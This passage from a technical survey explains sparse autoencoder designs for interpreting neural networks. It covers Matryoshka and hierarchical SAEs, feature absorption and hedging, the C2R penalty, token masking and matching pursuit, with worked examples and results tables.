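A design with the same name nests something else. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared vector space. Each of their reconstructions can draw on the whole dictionary, but each has a different quota of active features:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{k_i}\|_2^2,\qquad k_i=2^i$$

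Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{k}$ is the reconstruction from the $k$ strongest features. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either uniform or larger for smaller quotas. After training, the researchers drop the quota and use every feature with a positive strength.

With dictionaries of 6,144 features, the version that favours small quotas left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% for a TopK SAE with a quota of 256. About 83% of the first model's features were inactive on a typical image, but the roughly 1,050 active features still outnumbered the 768 dimensions of the vector they describe.

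Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the small quotas to capture coarse concepts and the larger ones to add detail. The loss does not require this, because the strongest features on a given input may be very specific. Suppose an image of a corgi has a quota of one feature. A complete "corgi" feature reconstructs the image better than "dog" does, so small quotas encourage the absorption that Bussmann and colleagues set out to prevent. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested for hierarchy by adding features in order of strength and checking that the reconstruction kept improving. It did, but this result only shows an order of importance within each image, and the test would not reveal a "dog" feature that misses corgis.

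### Hedging in the inner levels

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed that small SAEs often fail to learn clean general features. This is a problem for the original method because its inner levels are in effect small SAEs, and it relies on them to learn such features.

Their simplest example has a parent direction $\mathbf{f}_1$, a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{f}_2$ for what the child adds, and an SAE with only one feature. The parent is present alone on 30% of inputs and together with the child on 10%. Let the feature's direction be $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{f}_1+\sin\theta\,\mathbf{f}_2$, with the same direction for the encoder and the decoder. The error on an input is whatever lies outside that direction, so the average error is

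$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin2\theta)$$

A pure parent feature has $\theta=0$ and an error of 0.1. The error reaches its minimum of 0.07 when $\tan2\theta=2/3$, at an angle of about 17°, so the best single feature is $0.96\,\mathbf{f}_1+0.29\,\mathbf{f}_2$. Tilting the feature from the parent towards the child makes the reconstruction slightly worse on the 30% of inputs with only the parent and much better on the 10% with both. If 10% of inputs had only the parent and 30% had both, the best angle would be about 40°, and the feature would be an almost equal mixture of the two directions.

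This is feature hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix it here, because the mixed feature is active on exactly the same inputs as the pure one. A hedged "dog" feature would still detect every dog, but its direction would include part of the "corgi" direction, so steering a model towards dogs with it would also steer the model towards corgis.

Hedging is nearly the reverse of absorption. It comes from reconstruction error rather than sparsity, gets worse in narrower dictionaries rather than wider ones, and adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder rather than subtracting it.

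Zhang and colleagues met the same difficulty in their model of a family of concepts, where each child is a shared direction $\mathbf{v}$ plus a part of its own. To show that the first feature of a Matryoshka SAE would be $\mathbf{v}$, they needed an extra assumption, because the average activation also contains a little of every child. Under that assumption, they found that an SAE should keep a feature for a child's own part only if the penalty $\lambda$ on each active feature is below $\alpha^2$. In the earlier example with three children present, this lowers the limit from 0.375 to 0.25, so an SAE that has learned the parent loses the children's features at smaller values of $\lambda$.

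To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old features had mixed in content that belonged to the new ones, their decoder directions should change as the new features take over that content. Absorption would change the old features' encoders instead. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with movement along random directions. To control for the additional training, they also continued training a copy without the new features.

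On Gemma-2-2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging persisted at every width but was much greater at widths of 4,096 and below, which include the innermost level of Bussmann and colleagues' SAE. In one case they added a single feature, which learned to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used in those links and in links to other kinds of file.

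### Weighting the levels

Hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so they might cancel out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso give each level $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss. Setting every weight to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost level's weight to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

One experiment varied the weight on the inner level of a Matryoshka SAE, using artificial data with one parent concept and three child concepts. The inner level had one feature. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and each child on 15% of those. With a weight of 0 on the inner level, the parent feature showed absorption, and when only the inner level trained it, it showed hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the SAE represented all four concepts almost perfectly. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows which solutions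 are stable but not whether an SAE would find them.

No single weight suits every child. When the three children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight, about 0.17, still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. Frequencies vary far more in a real model.

For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 features, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inwards. A factor of 0.75 gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32. Over ten training runs per setting, a factor of about 0.75 outperformed both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at detecting concepts from a few features, on feature splitting, and at removing one class without affecting others. Absorption also stayed low. Higher factors did better on the test with biased classifiers, however, and the researchers could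 not explain why two tests of much the same ability disagreed.

Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights and decided against them. Absorption got worse when they weighted each level by the number of features it added, which for their five levels would give the innermost about 6% of the outermost's weight. This is compatible with the result in *Feature Hedging*, where the better factor reduces the inner weights far less. Another experiment by Bussmann and colleagues fits the hedging account. When they stopped the outer levels from influencing the inner features, absorption fell at low L0, but the features became worse for detecting concepts and for correcting biased classifiers.

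### A penalty on overlapping features

Two methods from 2026 also leave the architecture unchanged. The first, in *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is based on the observation that ordinary sparsity is measured on one input at a time. The harm from absorption is visible only across many inputs, where the representation of "dog" is split between two features.

Their penalty, cross-sample consistency regularization or C2R, therefore uses a whole batch of inputs. Let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the list of feature $i$'s strengths across the batch, and let $j$ be the feature whose decoder direction is most similar to that of $i$. The penalty over $n$ features is

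$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2+\|\mathbf{z}_j\|_2\big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative.

Take 100 inputs from the earlier example of absorption, 20 with only the parent and 10 with both parent and child, all at strength 1. An ordinary penalty prefers the absorbed dictionary, in which the child feature represents those 10 inputs alone with a strength of 1.41. The batch norms reverse the preference, with a lower sum for the faithful dictionary (left) than for the absorbed one (right):

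$$\sqrt{30}+\sqrt{10}=8.64,\qquad \sqrt{20}+\sqrt{20}=8.94$$

The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ makes a much larger difference. It is zero for the faithful pair, whose directions are perpendicular, and 0.5 for the absorbed pair, so the full penalty is 0 for the faithful dictionary and 4.47 for the absorbed one. In effect, C2R favours features that represent differences, as Park and colleagues recommended.

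Jin and colleagues prove that the norms discourage absorption, but only once it has passed a certain threshold. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of the absorbed pairs were past it. They compared C2R with other designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 features, an L0 of 100 and five training runs each. One of the others was OrtSAE, an earlier method that simply penalises similar directions:

| | Absorption | Similarity to nearest feature | Fidelity of Gemma's predictions |
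|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

C2R removes about two thirds of the absorption without making Gemma's predictions worse, but Matryoshka training removes more. Jin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs lose fidelity as a result. The loss is consistent across runs, but at 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would rarely affect which method to choose. The low similarity between features is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalty directly discourages similar directions.

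The ranking on absorption changed with the model. On Qwen3-8B, C2R had the lowest rate at 0.002, compared with 0.003 for Matryoshka, and even BatchTopK had only 0.007. On Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka had a slightly lower rate than C2R (0.035 compared with 0.041). Matryoshka SAEs also kept a small lead on both concept-removal tests, which supports Bussmann and colleagues' original results.

### Hiding words during training

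The second method changes the text the language model reads. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) gave each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "...", then trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They reasoned that SAEs learn overly specific features because certain words often occur together, and that masking would break up these patterns.

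They applied it to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features, so the results show what masking adds to nesting. On a score where higher means less absorption, they found:

| L0 | Pythia-160M, unmasked | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma-2-2B, unmasked | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

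Masking helped most at low L0, where absorption is worst, and made Gemma's scores slightly worse at L0s of 80 and 160. Hiding half of the tokens reduced absorption further on Pythia but lowered the variance explained from 72.2% without masking to 69.5%. At an L0 of 20, classifiers built on the masked SAEs' features also did better on unfamiliar data, gaining 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma. They were still less accurate than classifiers trained directly on the models' activations.

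Narayanaswamy and colleagues' explanation fits accidental associations between words better than it fits categories. "Short" still starts with S when the words around it are masked, and a corgi is a dog in every context. Masking may have produced the improvement by making the strengths of concepts vary more. In *A is for Absorption*, such variation made an absorbed parent feature partly active again in artificial data.

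### An order without parents

Unlike in an ordinary SAE, a feature's position in a Matryoshka SAE indicates which of the five levels it belongs to. Moving a feature from the first level to the last changes the loss, but swapping two features within a level does not. The position does not indicate which of the 2,048 features in the first level is the parent of "corgi", or whether "corgi" has a parent there.

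Even the order from general to specific is approximate. A feature is placed early if it reduces the error on many inputs, so its position depends on how common and how strong it is. A feature for one very frequent word could come before a feature for marsupials, even though the latter covers a whole class of animals. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that good hierarchical structure remains hard to achieve in SAEs trained on images, whether the design imposes the structure or leaves it to emerge.

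Bussmann and colleagues had to compare activations after training to draw trees of features. They trained separate SAEs of increasing size and looked at the tokens on which a feature in a larger SAE was active. If a feature in the next smaller SAE had similar enough activations on those tokens, they made it the parent. Some features had several qualifying parents, and for these they drew only the best match.

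## An autoencoder with a small dictionary for each general concept

A Matryoshka SAE can keep "dog" active on corgis, but it does not record that "corgi" belongs under "dog". Muchane and colleagues build that relation into the network with a hierarchical sparse autoencoder (H-SAE), which gives each general feature its own small dictionary. The features in that dictionary can be active only when the general feature is. The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which "corgi" is the sum of "dog" and whatever sets corgis apart from other dogs.

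### From parent to child in one pass

An H-SAE rebuilds an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ in five steps:

1. The top-level encoder computes a strength for every general feature and keeps the $k$ largest, as in a TopK SAE.
2. For each of these $k$ parents, a matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ compresses $\mathbf{x}$ into a short list of $s$ numbers.
3. The parent's own small encoder computes a strength for each child from those $s$ numbers and keeps only the largest.
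4. A small decoder turns that strength back into $s$ numbers, and a second matrix, $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$, expands them to full size.
5. The H-SAE adds up the contributions of all the parents and their chosen children.

As a formula, with $\mathcal{K}$ for the set of active parents, this is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}}\Big(z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j+\Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SAE}_1^{\,j}\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}\mathbf{x}\big)\Big)$$

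where $z_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the strength and direction of parent $j$, and $\mathrm{SAE}_1^{\,j}$ is its small autoencoder with a quota of one.

An H-SAE might encode the vector $(3, 2, 0.3)$ using a "dog" parent with direction $(1,0,0)$. The encoder outputs the first coordinate, 3, as the parent's strength. The parent's compressing matrix keeps the other two coordinates, $(2, 0.3)$. A "corgi" child with direction $(1,0)$ then has strength 2, and a "greyhound" child with direction $(0,1)$ has strength 0.3. The H-SAE keeps only the stronger child, "corgi", so the reconstruction is $(3,0,0)+(0,2,0)=(3,2,0)$, with a squared error of 0.09. The "corgi" child contains no copy of "dog" because the parent already supplies it.

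This changes the incentive behind feature absorption. In a flat TopK SAE, describing a corgi as "dog" plus a difference takes two places in the quota, while a complete "corgi" feature takes one. In an H-SAE, children don't count towards the top-level quota, so "dog" with its "corgi" child also takes one place. A child also cannot turn off its own parent, because it is available only when the parent is active.

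This protection applies only between a general concept and the features in its own small dictionary. The H-SAE could still learn a complete "corgi" feature at the top level, and that feature could absorb "dog" as it would in a flat dictionary.

Keeping one child per parent also follows from the geometry, because a dog has one breed and each breed sits at one corner of a simplex. But a simplex with 16 corners needs 15 dimensions, and Muchane and colleagues gave each family of 16 children only four dimensions and each family of 64 only eight. The children of one parent therefore can't all have independent directions. The H-SAE can still distinguish them because it only selects the one that fits best.

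### What the loss asks for

The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\beta\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{high}}\|_2^2+\lambda_1\frac{\|ED-\mathrm{diag}(ED)\|_F}{m^2-m}+\lambda_2\Big(\|\mathbf{z}\|_1+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}}\|\mathbf{z}_j\|_1\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second is the reconstruction error when only the parents are used, weighted by $\beta = 0.1$. Without the second term, a parent could just switch its children on or off, with the children encoding all the content.

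Together, these two terms amount to a Matryoshka loss with two levels and a small weight on the inner one, so they can also cause feature hedging. Suppose half of all dogs are corgis, $(1,1,0)$, and half are greyhounds, $(1,0,1)$. If the parent's direction is pure "dog", $(1,0,0)$, the parent alone leaves a squared error of 1 on every dog. If its contribution is the average dog, $(1,0.5,0.5)$, the error is 0.5. The children can correct either version exactly, using $(0,0.5,-0.5)$ and its opposite for the average, so the choice depends on the second term, which is lower for the average. Steering a model with this parent then adds half of the corgi direction and half of the greyhound direction along with "dog". With many equally common breeds, each breed's share would be small.

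The third term compares the encoder direction of each parent with the decoder direction of every other parent. $E$ and $D$ are the top-level encoder and decoder matrices, $m$ is the number of parents, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The term is zero when encoding a single feature's output activates only that feature. Muchane and colleagues added it to discourage duplicates, such as several features for "dog", and to make features easier to combine. They are unsure whether it achieves this. Its clearest benefit is preventing dead features, which never activate, and they use it in place of the extra loss that TopK SAEs usually need for that purpose.

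The third term does not penalize absorption between two parents. In the absorbed dictionary that Chanin and colleagues derived, the general feature's encoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_1-\delta\mathbf{f}_2$ and the specific feature's decoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_2+\delta\mathbf{f}_1$. Their dot product is $\delta-\delta=0$, and the dot product of the specific feature's encoder direction and the general feature's decoder direction is also zero. The third term is therefore zero for every degree of absorption.

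The last term is a small penalty, with a weight of 0.001, on the strengths of parents and children. It allows the H-SAE to use fewer features than the quota when the weakest add little. Muchane and colleagues consider neither the third term nor the fourth crucial to the design.

### A quarter of a million children for under 2% more work

Because the H-SAE runs only the families of active parents, most of its children cost nothing on a given input. Networks called mixtures of experts save computation in the same way. Take an H-SAE with 16,384 parents, 16 children each, a quota of 32, four-dimensional families and activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, the size in Gemma 2-2B. It has 262,144 children. Counting multiplications for one input gives:

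| Step | Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level encoder | 16,384 × 2,304 | 37,748,736 |
| Compressing for 32 families | 32 × 4 × 2,304 | 294,912 |
| Encoding the children | 32 × 16 × 4 | 2,048 |
| Decoding the chosen children | 32 × 4 | 128 |
| Expanding to full size | 32 × 4 × 2,304 | 294,912 |

The last four rows add up to 592,000, or about 1.6% of the first. A flat SAE with the same total number of features would need about 17 times as many multiplications in its encoder.

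The saving in storage is smaller. Each family has 18,560 weights, about four times as many as its parent's encoder and decoder directions contain, so the whole H-SAE is about five times as large as its top level. Muchane and colleagues found that the H-SAE trained slightly faster than the flat baseline, because the baseline's extra loss against dead features was slow in their implementation.

### Accuracy on Gemma's activations

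For the main experiment, Muchane and colleagues collected one billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B as it processed the first 256 tokens of each Wikipedia article. About half of the tokens were English, and the rest came from the 128 largest Wikipedias in other languages. Training each autoencoder took four passes over the full collection. The baselines were TopK SAEs, which reconstructed activations about as well as the public Gemma Scope SAEs.

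At every size, the H-SAEs left less variance unexplained than the flat SAEs, and Gemma's predictions worsened less when the researchers replaced its activations with the H-SAEs' reconstructions. This held with both 16 and 64 children per parent. An H-SAE with 64 children per parent matched a flat SAE that needed about four times the computation.

That is a large gain for the computation, but the two designs did not have equal resources. With a quota of 32, the flat SAE describes each input with 32 features, while the H-SAE can use 32 parents and 32 children. The H-SAE also stores far more features. Most of the computation is in the top-level encoder, so a flat SAE that uses four times the computation should have roughly four times as many features as the H-SAE has parents. The H-SAE has 65 features per parent (the parent and its 64 children), so it would have about 16 times as many features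 as the flat SAE it matched.

Grandien and colleagues compared the designs on more equal terms, using image data. Their flat TopK SAE had 6,144 features and a quota of 64. Their H-SAE had 361 parents with 16 children each, 6,137 features in all, and used 32 parents and 32 children per input. They trained both on vectors from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2 (trained on images alone), and on activations from layer 26 of Gemma 4's 35-layer language model, at the positions of image patches. The share of variance left unexplained was:

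| | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK SAE | 0.110 | 0.203 | 0.192 |
| H-SAE | 0.115 | 0.265 | 0.217 |

With the number of features held equal, the H-SAE was slightly less accurate than the flat SAE on CLIP and clearly less accurate on DINOv2. (On Gemma 4, the H-SAE did better on another measure, the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction.) The lower accuracy is expected from the architecture, because a flat SAE can combine any 64 of its features, whereas an H-SAE can use a child only with its own parent and never with a sibling. But this H-SAE needed less than a quarter of the flat SAE's multiplications. The two teams' results are compatible if children take little computation but are individually less useful than free-standing features. Differences in data and training could also contribute, as could the small number of parents (361) from which to choose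 32.

### Absorption and duplicates across languages

Muchane and colleagues also ran the first-letter benchmark from SAEBench. The H-SAEs showed less absorption than the flat SAEs, and their absorption rose more slowly as the dictionaries grew. That fits the change in incentives described above, since a wider H-SAE can place many of its specific features inside families. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the families from the effects of the other changes to the loss.

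They also ran their translation test for duplicated features on the H-SAE. For each pair of languages, the average number of differing features, out of a possible 16, was:

| Languages | Flat SAE | H-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| English and Spanish | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| English and German | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| French and Spanish | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| French and German | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Spanish and German | 9.3 | 7.5 |

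With the H-SAE, the two versions in each of the six language pairs shared 0.7 to 0.9 more of their eight strongest features. English and French versions, for example, shared 3.8 instead of 3.1. The improvement is moderate, and English and German versions still shared fewer than half.

A more general top level could produce this result without removing any duplicates. If the H-SAE's strongest features are broad ones, such as "punctuation", they will match across languages more often than narrow ones do, even if their children differ by language. That would count as a success for some uses, such as when someone wants a single feature for a concept in all languages.

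### Marriage, airports and pythons

In the largest H-SAE with 16 children per parent, one parent feature represents marriage. It activates on "nuptials" and "betrothed", on "Shaadi", a Hindi word for marriage, and on the title of a Serbian reality show about weddings. Its children include separate features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The divorce feature activates on "divorcée", "divorcing" and the film title *Divorce American Style*. The contexts that most strongly activate the children also include a proposed business "tie-up" involving the software company Oracle, which is related to marriage more by wording than by meaning.

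The family is easy to recognise and brings together features that a flat list would scatter, but divorce is not a kind of marriage. Other families also mix relations. A parent for airports has children for US airports, the word "airport" and the size of airports. A parent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford, a place within it. The architecture guarantees that a child is never active without its parent, but many relations besides subsumption can satisfy that condition, such as those between a part and its whole, a topic and its aspects, or a word and its spelling.

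In another example, Muchane and colleagues compared how the two designs describe a token from the name of Peyo, the creator of the Smurfs. The H-SAE used a parent for syllables that sound like "pay", its child for the spelling "Pey", and a separate feature for comic books. The flat SAE's 32 active features included ones for words ending in "ey", words with "Pe" and parts of artists' names, but none for comics. The H-SAE's description is better here, partly because it can include more detail at the same quota.

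The team chose these examples, though they also published a notebook with hundreds more. They did not compare the families with WordNet or any other labelled hierarchy, and they avoided general automated scores of interpretability, citing evidence that such scores mislead for abstract features. Their case that the H-SAE learns hierarchies of meaning therefore depends on readers inspecting the features. Grandien and colleagues tested for such hierarchies on image data and found that the children were hardly ever more specific than their parents.

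### What the ablations tested

To test which parts of the loss matter, Muchane and colleagues trained small H-SAEs on Gemma's unembeddings, the fixed vectors that the model stores for its tokens. They discarded rare and meaningless tokens, which left 186,032, and whitened the vectors as Park and colleagues had done. Each H-SAE had 2,048 parents with 32 children each and a quota of five. They trained one version with the full loss, one without the third term, one without the fourth and one without either, then read the words that most strongly activated each feature.

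They saw no obvious advantage for any version. This supports their view that the two terms are optional, but they judged by eye from a handful of words and published no scores for these comparisons. The ablations also did not vary the quota of one child, the size of the families or the weight on the parents' own reconstruction, which are more central to the design.

The examples do show that the second level often goes almost unused. In all four versions, the strongest parent for the token "Queen" was a feature for "king" words, with a strength just over 0.5, but the child selected under it had a strength below 0.005. Because the quota requires a child for every active parent, a child that counts as active may contribute almost nothing. Counting active children would therefore overstate how often an H-SAE finds a real refinement. For "Chicago", by contrast, a parent for US states had a clearly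 active child for Midwestern states.

The token "python" had two clearly active child features. One belonged to a parent feature for programming terms and responded to languages such as JavaScript and Kotlin. The other responded to "Python", but its parent was a feature for the word "pit". Both features in the second pair are interpretable, but their relation has more to do with letters than with meaning.

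Whitening made a much larger difference than either penalty. Without it, the features learned from unembeddings had no coherent meaning. In the main experiment, however, the team measured error in the ordinary, unwhitened coordinates of layer 20. They suggest that a different measure of error could greatly improve interpretability, but nobody knows which measure is right for internal layers, because the theory behind whitening covers only the last layer.

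### Two levels and a fixed number of places

An H-SAE has two levels, so "animal", "dog" and "corgi" cannot form a single chain. If "dog" is a child of "animal", there is no level below "dog" for breeds. Both can instead go at the top level, but then the H-SAE records no relation between them and absorption is possible again.

Every family also has the same number of children. Sixteen is far too few for dog breeds and more than enough for question words, for which one H-SAE learned a parent with children for "what", "where" and "who". If a concept has more kinds than its parent has children, one child must cover several kinds or other parents must cover some of them. Because only one child can be active at a time, a family cannot describe a dog as both a corgi and a puppy unless a single child covers that combination.

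Each child belongs to one parent, which is a problem when a concept falls under several. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that determines how many parents each feature should have. On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, it gave multiple parents to 1,670 of the 7,091 features with at least one parent (23.55%). One of these features responds to appellants in court cases. Its three parents respond to the language of appeals courts, to forms of the word "appeal" and to the parties in a lawsuit. All three are active on 91% of the tokens that activate the child.

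Shen and colleagues did not test an H-SAE, and the percentage depends on their criteria for a parent. A language model judged a sample of their multi-parent relations from the features' labels and accepted 75%. Still, the example is natural, and an H-SAE could represent it only imperfectly. It could activate all three parents and leave the appellant implicit in the combination. It could also store an appellant child in each family, but nothing would link the three copies, and they would reintroduce, inside the families, the duplication that the design was meant to remove.

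### HiSAE and concepts within concepts

Later work applies the idea to models that explain their predictions with named concepts. Such a model might first estimate whether a picture of a kitchen contains fruit, vegetables or pasta, and then use those estimates to identify the recipe. A user can correct a wrong concept and see how the prediction changes. But someone has to label the concepts in the training data, and detailed labels are expensive.

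In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used a variant of the H-SAE to find detailed concepts from coarse labels. Their earlier method, Concept Splitting, trained a flat SAE on a model's internal vectors for a labelled concept such as "fruit" and treated the learned features as sub-concepts. In the new version, they instead used a hierarchical SAE, called HiSAE, to look for sub-concepts such as "apple" and finer concepts such as "red apple" below them. The researchers then turned the discovered features into labels and trained a second model, Deep-HiCEM, to predict the whole tree of concepts.

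Like the H-SAE, HiSAE lets a child be active only with its parent, but it is simpler. Each child encoder reads the whole input vector instead of a compressed version, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. HiSAE has 4,096 parents with 512 children each, or about 2.1 million children in total. Up to 16 children of a parent can be active together, so they can represent an apple as both red and sliced.

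With 32 active parents, the quotas allow 544 active features. Hill and colleagues' concept vectors have only 16 numbers each, so far fewer features could reconstruct them. The quotas therefore do little to make HiSAE describe each vector with few features, and its features might be less specialised than those of an SAE with a tight quota.

Only one of their five datasets has labels for the third level. It has 12,000 computer-generated pictures of kitchens, with five varieties of apple, five of potato and three of pepper. The team matched discovered concepts to a list of ingredients and varieties that they had withheld from training. They scored the results with ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, and more than half of the varieties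 had a match in each of HiSAE's three training runs.

These averages include only discovered concepts that matched a withheld one with a score above 0.7, so concepts with no clear meaning did not lower them. The kitchen tests also did not include a comparison with a flat SAE on the varieties, so it is unclear whether the hierarchy helped to find them or only to arrange them.

The extra level did little harm on the other four datasets, where scores for discovered sub-concepts were within 0.03 of those from Concept Splitting. Accuracy on the final task was never more than one percentage point lower on any of the five datasets. Correcting discovered concepts by hand often improved the final prediction, but some corrections made no difference and others made it worse, particularly in the kitchens. Hill and colleagues suspect that some of the discovered labels are inaccurate or biased. For example,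 if a feature labelled "apple" responds only to apples in certain recipes, marking an apple as present can also give the model false information about the recipe.

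## Extracting features one after another with matching pursuit

An H-SAE chooses its parents the way a flat SAE chooses its features, by scoring all the candidates at once and keeping the strongest. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that this step determines which concepts an SAE can find. Each feature is active in some region of activation space, and the encoder's design limits the shapes that region can have. If none of those shapes fits a concept, the SAE will miss part of the concept or mix it with others.

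### The shapes that encoders allow

In an SAE with a ReLU, a feature is active wherever $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b>0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. A single feature can therefore match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same limit applies to JumpReLU, a variant in which each feature has its own learned threshold. In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ features with the highest scores are active. Leaving offsets aside, doubling the length of the activation vector doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the vector's direction alone determines which features are active. Using a TopK SAE thus assumes that concepts differ in angle, and that they all need the same number of dimensions, because every input gets $k$ features.

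Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features detected a cluster perfectly when a flat boundary could isolate it, but their F1 score never exceeded 0.5 otherwise. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The team concluded that no design suits every kind of concept. But the concepts in these tests were mutually exclusive, so no input contained both a parent and its child.

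Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, extended the argument to hierarchies. If an activation is a sum of unit-length feature directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ with strengths $z_j$, the dot product with one of those directions is

$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}=z_i+\sum_{j\neq i}z_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with its own. An encoder with its own weights can cancel some of this interference, but not all when there are more features than dimensions. Scoring all features at once therefore works best when their directions are nearly perpendicular. Sibling concepts such as "bird" and "mammal" are harder to score this way because their vectors are similar.

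### Choose, subtract, repeat

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993 as a method for signal processing, scores the features again after every choice:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the remainder.
2. Compute the dot product of the remainder with every feature direction, and choose the feature with the largest.
3. Record that dot product as the feature's strength, and subtract the feature's contribution from the remainder.
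4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remainder is small enough or the number of steps reaches a limit.

With $\mathbf{r}_0=\mathbf{x}$, each step is

$$i_t=\arg\max_i\ \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}_{t-1},\qquad z_t=\mathbf{d}_{i_t}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{t-1},\qquad \mathbf{r}_t=\mathbf{r}_{t-1}-z_t\,\mathbf{d}_{i_t}$$

Costa and colleagues built an autoencoder, MP-SAE, around this procedure. It has no separate encoder weights because it uses the same directions to choose features and to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts these directions to minimize the final remainder.

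Take a "dog" feature with direction $(1,0,0)$ and two features for what distinguishes breeds from other dogs, "corgi" with $(0,1,0)$ and "greyhound" with $(0,0.6,0.8)$. Both breed features are perpendicular to "dog", but they overlap with each other. For a corgi with activation $(3,2,0)$, the scores develop as follows:

| | dog | corgi | greyhound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | dog |
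| Step 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | corgi |
| Afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Greyhound's score of 1.2 came entirely from its overlap with "corgi" and disappears once matching pursuit subtracts the corgi part. An encoder that uses the same directions but scores everything once computes only the first row. If it selects two features, it chooses "dog" and "corgi", as matching pursuit does.

The one-pass encoder and matching pursuit select different features if the dog component is weaker. For the activation $(1,3,0)$, the initial scores are 1 for "dog", 3 for "corgi" and 1.8 for "greyhound". The one-pass encoder keeps "corgi" and "greyhound" and drops the parent, "dog", with a squared error of 4.24. Matching pursuit chooses "corgi", which leaves a residual of $(1,0,0)$, then chooses "dog" and reconstructs the activation exactly.

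### Perpendicular across levels

Costa and colleagues call the structure of this small dictionary conditional orthogonality. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of feature $i$ in the hierarchy, then

$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j=0\quad\text{whenever}\quad \ell(i)\neq\ell(j)$$

Features on the same level may overlap. Park and colleagues found that a parent is perpendicular to what its own child adds. Conditional orthogonality comes from this geometry but also requires "dog" to be perpendicular to whatever sets robins apart from other birds.

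Matching pursuit suits such a dictionary because the remainder is always perpendicular to the feature just chosen. Subtracting "dog" leaves the scores of all the breed features unchanged, while subtracting "corgi" lowers the score of any sibling that overlaps with it. By Pythagoras, each step also reduces the squared error by exactly $z_t^2$, so an extra step never makes the reconstruction worse. Users can therefore change the number of extracted features after training, whereas a TopK SAE often gets worse when they raise $k$ above its training value.

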